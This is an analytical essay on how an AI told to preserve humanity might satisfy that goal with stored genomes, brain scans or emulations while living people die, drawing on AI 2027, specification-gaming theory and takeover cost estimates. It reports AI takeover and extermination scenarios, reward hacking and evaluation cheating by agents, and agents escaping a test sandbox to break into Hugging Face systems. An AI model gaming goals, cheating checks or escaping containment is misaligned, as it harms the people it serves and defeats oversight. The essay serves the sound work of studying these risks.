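# Stored copies and simulations in place of living humans: how an AI could meet a goal of human survival while people die

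## How a goal of human survival could be met without living humans

An AI system with the goal of keeping humanity in existence needs a test for whether humanity still exists. If stored genomes, recorded brains or simulated people pass that test, the system can meet its goal even after every living human has died. Writers on AI risk have mostly raised this possibility in passing, in footnotes, forum comments and the endings of scenarios. It raises the older philosophical questions of whether a copy of a person is that person and what it takes for humankind to go on existing.

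*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast published in April 2025, describes a detailed version of this outcome in one of its two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company declines to slow down, its superhuman AI makes a deal with a Chinese rival AI, and their joint successor, Consensus-1, gains effective control of the world. By mid-2030 the remaining people are in the way of its factories. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the brains of the dead "for future study or revival". Five years later, human genomes and brain scans are stored in a memory bank. Bioengineered creatures, which resemble people roughly as corgis resemble wolves, spend their days in something like offices, expressing approval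 of the AI's results.

Whether humanity has survived depends on the survival criterion, the test an AI applies to decide whether humanity still exists. *AI 2027* includes a footnote about its brain scans: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." Yet its closing line describes a glorious future for Earth-born civilization "but not with us". Both remarks are defensible because they rest on different criteria. An AI would also reach different conclusions depending on which published definition of survival it adopted.

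*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction in the strict biological sense as the absence of any living members of *Homo sapiens*. By that definition, humanity is extinct once the drones have killed everyone, whatever the memory bank holds. The paper adds that anyone who wants successors to count would first have to define continuity.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, was defining catastrophe, not setting a goal for a machine, but her discussion shows how much the verdict depends on the definition. She argues against fixating on the human species, since a successor with the same intelligence and sentience might matter just as much. Her best extinction-based definition is therefore the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Consensus-1 originated on Earth and is certainly intelligent, so the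 verdict under this definition depends on whether it, or the creatures in the offices, can feel anything. Nick Bostrom's older phrase, which the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) repeats, is "Earth-originating intelligent life". This phrase doesn't require sentience, so the machines alone would count as survival (though Bostrom also counts the permanent loss of a desirable future as an existential catastrophe, and this ending may well qualify). Under a criterion that accepted stored records, humanity would count as surviving in the memory bank even if nobody were awake anywhere.

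Consensus-1 was not applying any of these tests. Its goals descend from those of an earlier system, Agent-4, which the authors summarise as doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and protecting its own power. Concern for what humans want was almost wholly absent. A drive for knowledge would be enough to explain the archive. So the ending illustrates the outcome, and a different story has to supply the cause. (The same team has since produced another scenario, Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents as an attempt to picture the transition going well.)

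### Why anyone would set so thin a goal

Human values as a whole are hard to set as an AI's goal. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, argues that nobody can yet define human values clearly enough for an AI to optimise them reliably, and that people would first have to agree on whose values count. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI extinction risk, Yudkowsky and Soares think it looks "sheerly impossible" to load every crucial human preference into an AI, with the right trade-offs and with room for moral progress. They see more hope in principle in pointing an AI indirectly at whatever people are trying to do, but compare that proposal to alchemy for AIs built as they are today.

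Human survival seems easier to define and agree on than a fuller set of values. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) chose human extinction, rather than the wider class of global catastrophes, as the outcome for technical researchers to focus on because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They were choosing a research focus, not an AI's objective, but the same qualities make survival attractive as an objective. A designer who doubts that a richer goal can be specified correctly might ask a first powerful system only to ensure that humanity survives, and leave the rest of ethics for later.

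Short rules also have practical merits. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document meant to shape the character of its AI model Claude, explains that bright-line rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. Anthropic also warns that people and models can apply such rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps a few for the highest stakes. One requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026).

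That rule is minimal, but it forbids an act, whereas a survival goal specifies a result and leaves the means open. Those can include means that kill people. None of these authors recommends survival as an AI's sole objective, and an AI with exactly that objective is hypothetical for now. Either way, the word "humanity" needs an interpretation.

### What might stand in for a living human

Here, a living human is a biological human being who is alive now, rather than stored, emulated or planned. A substitute is anything an AI keeps or makes in place of living humans that its survival criterion might accept. The table lists substitutes from least to most like a living person, except for the behavioural simulation, which has no clear place in that order.

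| Substitute | What remains | What has ended |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence | A data file of genetic code | Every body and mind, and every cell that could use the code |
| Frozen cells and embryos | Biological material that might grow again after thawing | Everyone who had a life, along with their memories and relationships |
| Brain scan | A record of one person's brain structure | The body, and all thought and experience |
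| Paused emulation | A working model of one person's mind, halted | The body, and all mental activity for as long as the pause lasts |
| Running emulation | Mental activity modelled on one person's | The biological body |
| New humans grown later | Living people with human genes | Every earlier individual, and any culture that nobody passed on |
| *Behavioural simulation (outside the order)* | Patterns in what people said and did | The body, the brain and any record of the brain's structure |

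A genome bank stores DNA sequences and frozen cells or embryos, from which someone might grow new humans. It preserves what people inherit but not what they learned. A genome is also a poor record of a particular person, since identical twins have nearly the same genome and are different people.

A brain scan is specific to one person, but no thinking happens until someone runs the scan or uses it to rebuild a brain. An emulation, also called an upload, is a running computer model built from a particular person's scan and meant to reproduce that person's mind. Whether it would succeed is partly a technical question and partly a philosophical one. Pausing an emulation stops the mental activity but keeps the exact state from which it could resume.

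A behavioural simulation can seem more alive than a brain scan while preserving much less of the person. For example, a chatbot trained on someone's letters and messages may produce the sentences that person would have written, even though it is not modelled on the structure of their brain. If an AI checked whether humanity had survived by looking for human-like conversation, a large enough collection of such chatbots could pass the test.

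New humans grown later would be as human as anyone alive today, but they would come after a period with no living humans. *Epistle to the Successor*, an essay addressed to a future AI, treats eliminating humanity's ecosystem and resurrecting it afterwards as a real option for the AI, but argues that this would probably take a lot of resources. Regrown humans might also be altered to suit the AI, as the creatures in *AI 2027* illustrate.

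Several of these substitutes are restorable backups, stored records that someone could use to bring back a person or a population, but only if they had both the will and the means. The scans in the race ending are kept for study or revival, and the story ends without anyone being revived from them.

### Surviving people and a surviving species

"Human survival" can mean that the particular people alive today continue to exist (individual survival) or that humankind continues to exist, whichever individuals make it up (species survival).

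In ordinary history, the human species survives while its individual members die. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead, and humankind still exists. An AI that let everyone now alive die and then raised a new population from frozen embryos would reach the same result in a far worse way, with a period in between when no humans were alive.

The reverse case needs technology that nobody has. Suppose everyone alive agrees to a brain scan that destroys the brain, and each person then wakes as an emulation. If an emulation continues the person it came from, which philosophers dispute, every individual has survived but *Homo sapiens* has not. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's biological test, this is extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power, and its definitions lead to the opposite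 conclusion. Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection. He counts extinction only if literally every human is dead in this sense, so this case would not qualify.

Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would not accept it even on reflection, so the same scan could count as killing one person but not another. The distinction is odd as metaphysics, though it makes ethical sense. It also means that no one could tell from the stored data alone whether the person had died. Greenblatt also excludes humans whom an AI might later simulate or create with no causal link to people now living, so their existence would not undo an extinction under his definition.

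An instruction to preserve "humanity" does not specify which kind of survival its author meant. Most people giving it would presumably want both and would not think to say so.

### Two ways to get there

An AI could sincerely try to preserve humanity or save lives, but interpret that goal so loosely that it accepts substitutes for living humans. The LessWrong post *What are some scenarios where an aligned AGI actually helps* describes this happening with an AI that its author calls aligned. Because more than 100,000 people die every day, an AI determined to save every life uploads everyone, including those who object. If uploading requires destructive scans, an onlooker would see something like the killing of all mankind. In a variant, the AI finds no way to stop people from harming themselves and each other, so it puts them all into cryogenic sleep. This case is harder to classify because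 the people keep their bodies and may one day wake, but are in storage until then.

The problem here is the criterion, and better wording might fix it. One option is to add a continuity clause, which requires living humans to exist without a gap, or with an unbroken causal link to those alive today.

The outcome could also come from a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ badly from what its developers intended. Such an AI was never trying to satisfy anyone's survival criterion, so a continuity clause would have no effect on it. It may still have some use for people or for records of them. Redwood Research's notes start from the claim that an AI with complete power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. A very small motive might be enough to prevent that, because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources.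 The AI might have a faint preference for keeping people alive, or expect compensation from others who care about humans, such as aliens it meets later. But a faint preference might lead only to a substitute. Greenblatt allows that the AI could destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and upload them.

He puts the chance of at least a small motive at perhaps 85%. Allowing for other ways people could die, he expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now living, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25%. These are personal judgements from notes he calls low-effort and very speculative. One reader replied that he could not go above 10–15% for the AI caring even a little. If some human-related goal did survive training, that reader expected low-fidelity simulated humans praising the AI around the clock, which is close to a behavioural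 simulation.

An earlier exchange raised the same point. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI indifferent to humans would use up the energy and matter they depend on. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that indifference is doubtful, since there are many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilization that made it. He put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%. Soares conceded that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. But he would still say those people had died, and he does not count building an optimised imitation of humans as sparing them. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call the result, as well as what the AI would do.

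Yudkowsky and Soares later explained why they expect so little from an AI that cares only slightly about humans. A weak preference about humans would interact with the AI's other preferences, and an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to edit them too. In one of their examples, an AI decides it cannot spare much physical matter for humans, so it digitises all their brains and leaves them in a simulated environment, where whoever first masters the controls becomes permanent dictator. They use this example to show how such caring could go wrong, but they expect that the AI would not start down that path at all.

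## Why an optimising system would pick the cheapest thing that counts

Suppose an AI has a goal of its own, such as expanding industry or doing research, and must also keep humanity in existence. Let U(x) measure how well an outcome x serves the AI's own goal. Let S(x) be the survival criterion, equal to 1 if humanity counts as surviving in x and 0 if it does not. The AI then has to

maximise U(x) subject to S(x) = 1.

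The constraint S only sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. If a world full of living humans and a world containing only a genome bank both satisfy S, then S gives the AI no reason to prefer the world with living humans. The AI chooses between them by U alone, and U will usually be higher in the world where the AI used fewer resources to satisfy S.

Suppose a toy world has 100 people and 1,000 units of resources. Every unit the AI doesn't spend on survival adds one unit to U. The numbers are invented.

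| Option | Cost | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 100 people alive | 100 | 900 | 1 |
| Run an emulation of each person | 1 | 999 | 1 |
| Store a genome for each person | 0.0001 | 999.9999 | 1 |

Keeping nothing would leave all 1,000 units, but it fails S. Among the options that pass, the AI picks the genomes. It would do this even if keeping everyone alive used only a thousandth of a unit, because a strict maximiser takes any gain, however small. If someone tightened S to exclude stored data, the AI would pick the emulations instead.

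Two things could reverse the order. People might do work that is worth more to the AI than the 100 units they use, or getting rid of them might take a lot of resources. Both could well be true in an AI's early years, when it needs human labour and humans can still fight back. But these are facts about U, and they stop being true once the AI has its own robots and weapons, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

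### Partial credit for copies

A designer might think the trouble lies in the yes-or-no test, and give substitutes partial credit instead. Say a living human counts for 1, an emulation for 0.5 and a stored genome for 0.001. With n for the number of each, the AI now maximises

n(living) + 0.5 × n(emulations) + 0.001 × n(genomes).

Suppose the system has 100 units to spend, just enough to support the 100 people, at the same prices as before. Spending everything on living humans scores 100. Spending everything on emulations buys 10,000 of them and scores 5,000. Spending everything on genome records buys 100 million of them and scores 100,000, even though each record counts for only a thousandth of a person. The system therefore buys genome records and has nothing left to support the 100 people.

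A system that maximises a weighted sum like this one spends its whole budget on whatever has the most weight per unit of cost. Because a genome here costs a millionth as much as a living human, the system would choose living humans only if a genome counted for less than a millionth of a person. That threshold falls as storage gets cheaper, so a weight that is low enough this year could later be too high.

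Diminishing returns help, but how much they help depends on the formula more than most designers would expect. If the designer takes the square root of each count before weighting it, the best plan keeps about 4 of the 100 people alive. With logarithms instead, about 67 live, because each kind's share of the budget depends only on its weight, not on how much of the budget each unit uses.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

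Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this trade in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. The physically possible states s are those where C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI maximises a proxy objective that rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the rest.

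The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its floor. If an ignored attribute were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled yet.

The paper notes that this outcome need not be bad, and its second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute the proxy leaves out must have a low enough minimum. For any outcome, however bad, a low enough minimum then guarantees that optimisation ends somewhere at least as bad. The paper's example is a recommender system that has to balance ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being.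 The designers put only two of the four into the proxy. Whichever two they choose, total utility rises for a while and then falls below where it started.

The number of living humans is an attribute with a floor of zero. If S accepts a genome bank, then S does nothing to hold that number up, and neither does U unless people are useful to the AI. The swap in the proof is therefore open: fewer people, the same S, a slightly higher U. If S accepted only living humans, removing the last of them would break the constraint. (The theorem has no yes-or-no condition in it, so this extends the authors' argument and isn't a direct application of their result.)

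The argument assumes that C rises with every attribute, so each person takes up resources that could raise the proxy. Having a whole galaxy to use doesn't by itself break this assumption. An AI with a goal of ever more factories has a use for the Earth's matter however much it owns elsewhere, so it still gains from the swap, only by less. The assumption does fail if people live on resources that do nothing for U. The argument also fails if U has a ceiling that the AI can reach with plenty of resources to spare, because that breaks the separate assumption that the proxy can always rise. In either case the AI is indifferent to the swap, and the faintest preference for living people would be enough for it to keep them. Where the gain from the swap is tiny, a slightly stronger preference would do, which is close to the hope in Redwood Research's notes on takeover.

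Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two repairs. The first is to make the AI hold every unmentioned attribute constant while it works on the others. This removes the problem in theory, but it is hard to implement when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The second is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals, which works if the AI wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the AI might be wasteful, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off at once. The second repair also requires that the AI not hinder people from changing its objective. This is a demanding condition for a survival goal, because once an AI has replaced people with stored genomes, nobody is left to correct it.

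### Extreme solutions, and patches that move them

The theorem concerns quantities that an objective ignores, but a related problem arises within the category that the objective names. *Edge instantiation*, an article on a hypothesis of Yudkowsky's, uses Bill Hibbard's proposal to train AIs to make humans smile as its standard example. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. More faces fit if each is smaller, so the best-scoring face is as small as a face can be and looks nothing like the ones Hibbard had in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observes more generally that optimising some variables tends to send the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

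A survival criterion constrains only the features of human life that it checks. If it checks only for human DNA, the AI could meet it while bodies, minds and companionship disappear. If it counts human minds, the AI has a reason to look for the smallest system that the criterion would count as one.

Setting a modest target doesn't obviously help. Suppose the AI's only goal is for S to equal 1, so it has no reason to save resources for factories. It can still try to make success more likely. *Edge instantiation* describes an AI that floods a workplace to raise its certainty that a cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%. An AI with a survival goal could therefore have a reason besides saving resources to replace living humans, who catch diseases and start wars, whereas a million copies of a genome bank scattered around the solar system would be very hard to lose. The AI might keep the people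 as well, as one more copy, unless it judged that they put the genome banks at risk.

Telling the AI to accept any plan that is at least 99.9% likely to succeed doesn't help much either. Keeping humans alive and storing genomes in a bank could both meet that threshold, and the choice between them could then depend on some minor step in the AI's planning, perhaps one that favours plans using less storage space.

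Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding a bad solution by name tends to fail. The next-best plan is often whichever plan outside the ban's wording is most similar to the forbidden one. In the main example, programmers build an AI to produce human happiness and find it planning to give people heroin. When they ban heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they ban all the listed drugs, it starts designing a new one. Further patches lead it to pay humans to administer the drugs, then to plan an advertising campaign for heroin. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is too capable for anyone to edit.

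The same could happen with a survival goal. If the designer rules out DNA sequences, the AI might freeze embryos. If the designer then rules out anything frozen, the AI might run emulations, perhaps very slowly to save power. If the designer requires living human bodies, the AI might comply with the fewest resources by keeping a handful of people under permanent sedation. Each new rule excludes only what the designer has just thought of, so the AI can still choose any other option that counts.

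Arbital lists three conditions for this pattern: the AI chooses plans by their results, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every plan similar to a forbidden one, and the AI lacks a complete specification of what people value. The pattern doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, where a programmer can check every square, but preserving something human is a much richer domain. The article recommends giving an AI a conservative list of permitted strategies instead of a growing list of banned ones.

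Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this is mainly an argument against one kind of design. He thought nobody sensible would build an AI to maximise an explicit quantity and then add ad hoc penalties, because that "looks totally doomed", and that advanced systems might not pursue explicitly represented goals at all. The reply was that other designs, including AIs that choose whatever a human overseer would approve of, will probably contain a maximising step once someone fills in the details. Neither side had a working system as evidence for its view.

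### How often AI agents take the shortcut

Today's AI agents are language models trained partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They don't contain a formula like the ones above, but researchers can still observe whether they engage in reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task while ignoring its purpose.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes OpenAI's model o3 working on programming tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring system had already computed and disabled the timing check. It reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. METR suspects the difference was partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second set.

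Later benchmarks deliberately give agents a chance to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine agents on assignments in ten categories, from proving a conjecture to playing chess. In most of them, the wording made clear that the agent should do its own work, and the files contained a clue leading to the answer. An agent counted as cheating if it deliberately read the answer, but not if it only found the clue. Averaged over the categories, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues and made less use of those they found.

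Other measurements show a similar spread. *BAITBENCH* (2026), by Prasad, Anto, Eshuijs and colleagues, puts optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks. Kimi K2.5 took them least often, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, at 76.1%. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), no model's rate exceeds 13.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, the version just before Opus 4.6, scores zero. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

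*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against averaging rates like these, because they depend on the task, the software around the model and the rule for what counts as a hack. When Phan and colleagues reran another group's chess test, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% after they changed one sentence of the prompt. The original sentence asked the agent to beat the best chess programs in existence, which it could not do by fair play, and the new one mentioned "other players".

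The most serious case happened by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software, with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. The models got out of the test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

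OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a fuller account, which names reward hacking as a primary driver. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. But some had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so many continued the attack. OpenAI's own grader made no such check, and the extra effort gained them nothing. An AI with a survival criterion would also have to act on its own estimate of what the criterion accepts, and that estimate could be too strict or too lenient.

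This evidence supports the claim that capable agents under pressure to score well often take routes their users would reject, but it doesn't show that an AI would replace people with genomes. No experiment has given an AI the goal of human survival to see what it would count as survival. A model might well copy a colleague's protein design but refuse to do something as serious as letting everyone die. Even in July, some agents declined to join in, including one that came across the others' plans and reasoned that they were "clearly unethical."

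### Understanding the goal and being moved by it

A natural reply to the whole argument is that capable language models understand "keep humanity alive" much as people do. If asked whether a freezer full of embryos would satisfy the request, a current model would almost certainly answer no. On this view, the designer can ask in plain English and rely on the model to understand the request, rather than write S as a formula and then patch it.

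The reply is a strong objection to the toy model, which assumed that the AI mechanically applies a fixed criterion. It shows that the AI is much less likely to misunderstand the request. But a system can know what its designer meant and still act on something else. *Edge instantiation* says that most possible objectives don't take account of "what we really meant" unless someone constructs them to.

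After o3 had produced its plan to copy the precomputed answer in METR's tests, METR asked it whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Telling it beforehand to solve a task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. In Phan and colleagues' protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's submission would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, then opened the file in its next action.

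On some tasks, though, o3 reliably judged that its hacks were what the user wanted. When questioned afterwards, the models in the British tests called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They may have misjudged the rules or been unwilling to admit breaking them, and it is hard to tell which from their answers.

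There is also good evidence that stating the intent changes what some models do. Phan and colleagues added a one-line reminder to their prompts and measured the average score again:

| Model | No reminder | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

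A short sentence removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated slightly more when told to do its own work. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points. Models therefore vary widely in how closely they follow an intention they understand, and some already follow it closely.

It is less clear why the reminders work. Phan and colleagues note that an explicit ban can signal that someone may be checking. Their data count somewhat against that explanation, since agents that voiced suspicion of an honesty test cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the rest. If the explanation is right, though, it matters here, because a model that behaves well only under supervision would be a poor choice to protect humanity. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may stop the cheating,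 but METR worries that developers who do this may instead teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

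## What it costs to keep people alive, and what it costs to store them

A strict maximiser would replace living humans with stored ones for even a tiny gain. An AI with some slight concern for living people would weigh that concern against the resources needed to keep them alive. Much of the argument about what such an AI would do is therefore about the resources each option requires, and a few of those amounts are easy to work out.

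### Bodies and sunlight

An adult body at rest uses energy at a rate of roughly 100 watts. For 8.2 billion people that comes to

100 W × 8.2 billion = 8.2 × 10¹¹ W.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the Sun's output as 4 × 10²⁶ W. All human bodies together use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of that. In 65 nanoseconds, the Sun emits enough energy to run them for a year, and in about a minute it emits enough for a billion years.

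People need more than the energy their bodies burn. Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, which is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. The most generous arrangement would leave Earth all the sunlight it gets today. Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so its share of the light is

(6,371 km ÷ 149.6 million km)² ÷ 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses the same figure against people who expect an AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that captures its light, and asks how much light the AI would lose by leaving a hole for Earth. Proportionally, it is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion fortune, and Arnault says no. The comparison shows that a request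 isn't granted just because it is small relative to what someone has. But Arnault might spend $77 on somebody he cared about slightly, so the comparison leaves open whether an AI would have a reason to give up the light.

### Genomes and brain scans

A person's genome, counting the copies from both parents, has about 6.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

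6.2 billion × 2 bits ≈ 1.55 gigabytes per person
1.55 gigabytes × 8.2 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ bytes for everyone.

Human genomes are nearly identical, so recording only the differences might cut the total a hundredfold.

Brain scans are much harder to price, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need. A scan that kept only a wiring diagram, with 10 bytes for each of the 100 trillion connections between neurons, would take a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) per person and 8 × 10²⁴ bytes for everyone. A scan might instead keep the raw microscope images, which take up 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre in one well-known sample of human brain tissue. At that rate, a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes, and everyone's brains would take 1.4 × 10³¹, nearly two million times as much as the wiring diagrams.

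Laboratory experiments have stored data in DNA at roughly 200 petabytes per gram. At that density, the DNA needed would weigh about 65 grams for everyone's genome data, 40 tonnes for the wiring diagrams and 70 million tonnes for the raw images. The raw images would take more than 8 kilograms of DNA per person, several times the weight of the brain itself.

Even the heaviest archive needs very little power once it exists, whereas a living person needs 100 watts for life. Running emulations fall in between. A brain uses about 20 watts, so an emulation as efficient as a brain would still need a fifth of the power a living person does. Emulations could use thousands of times less power than people only if their hardware were far more efficient than the brain or they ran very slowly.

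### The cost of waiting

For an AI that wants to settle as much of the universe as possible, these running costs are negligible compared with the cost of a late start. The expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that a civilisation leaving now at close to the speed of light could affect everything within 16.5 billion light years, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost per year is

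3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies, a year. A month's delay loses roughly one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy.

Redwood Research's notes on fatalities from AI takeover rely on a delay of this kind. Greenblatt argues that an AI that expanded its industry at full speed would wreck the human habitat, perhaps by boiling the oceans. To keep people alive, it could build freely until it could make shelters, then hold back while it moved everyone into them. He guesses that this would delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Sparing Earth and building more in space would probably delay it by less than a year, and by about three years at most. By Ord's figure, a three-year delay would lose 6 parts in 10 billion of the AI's eventual resources, which fits Greenblatt's estimate that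 preserving Earth would use up less than a billionth of them.

Greenblatt suggests that keeping people only as uploads might take more like a trillionth of the AI's resources. By Ord's figure, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about 44 hours. If delay is what matters, this estimate implies that scanning more than 8 billion people would hold up the AI for only that long.

Comparing power is another way to check that delay accounts for most of the loss. Ord estimates the starlight of the whole reachable region at 4 × 10⁴⁶ W. A month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of that, about 7 × 10³⁵ W, which is the output of 1.7 billion Suns. An AI that had already accepted that delay could let people keep the Sun permanently by giving up less than a billionth of what it had lost to the delay.

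Some of these figures are much firmer than others:

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power used by all human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | Measurement |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | Geometry |
| Everyone's genome | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ bytes, uncompressed | Measurement |
| Everyone's brain scan | 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10³¹ bytes | Guess about the detail needed |
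| Reachable galaxies lost per year of delay | 1 in 5 billion | Physics, if the standard cosmological model is right |
| Delay from moving people into shelters | Probably under a month | Greenblatt's guess |
| Cost of keeping people only as uploads | About a trillionth | Greenblatt's guess |

Ord's proportions hardly change for spacecraft speeds between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. But they depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, which he says is not settled science.

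### A tiny share or whole galaxies

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. He, too, thought that sparing them would mainly delay the AI, more likely by a month than a year. He argued that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on many things, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because the AI would gain so little, any preference it had for or against people would matter more than the resources. He complained that Soares's post had skipped the question of whether the AI would have such a preference. Soares agreed that he hadn't thought much about it, and said the post was only meant to explain what an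 indifferent AI would do.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought it was a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is still about 20 galaxies, and the AI might have a use for all of them. In the reader's analogy, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they also want variety.

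Two simple formulas show where the sides differ. Let G be the number of galaxies the AI ends up with, and let L be 1 if people stay alive and 0 if they don't. Suppose the AI maximises

G + w × L.

A month's delay costs a quarter of a galaxy, so the AI keeps people alive only if w is more than 0.25, meaning that it values all of living humanity above a quarter of a galaxy of whatever else it wants. If ten times as many galaxies were within reach, the same delay would cost ten times as many of them, and w would have to be ten times larger. Now suppose it maximises

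log G + k × L.

Only the proportion lost matters here, so the number of galaxies makes no difference. The AI keeps people alive if k is more than about one part in 60 billion.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant something like the second formula, a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources even after learning how much one has. He accepted that an AI might prefer a world with people in it and still not spare them, if that preference was weaker than its desire for more galaxies. He also accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans, since it would have no reason to favour the creatures already using the matter. But he argued that people aren't like that, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

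His critics thought the comparison with people was the weak point. One said that proportional caring describes humans well but not AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Another thought that a superintelligence whose preferences were so insensitive to scale would be much less capable in general. Greenblatt answered that an advanced AI's preferences might be very inhuman and still not be linear in resources. This seems to be the real disagreement, and evidence about it is hard to get, because no trained model has ever faced a choice about giving up a galaxy's worth of resources, and a model's answers about such a choice may be a poor guide to its behavior.

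How much an AI would give up to keep people alive depends heavily on whether it counts lost computation or the share of matter used. Another reader assumed that each person needs 100 times their own weight in matter, or about 8 tonnes, to live in minimal comfort. If an AI could turn that matter into the best computer physics might allow, it would forgo about 10³⁹ operations for each second that one person lived. All the computers that existed when the reader wrote would need some 3 billion years to do that much work. The reader concluded that biological humans had no chance. Yet 8 tonnes each for 8.2 billion people is about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

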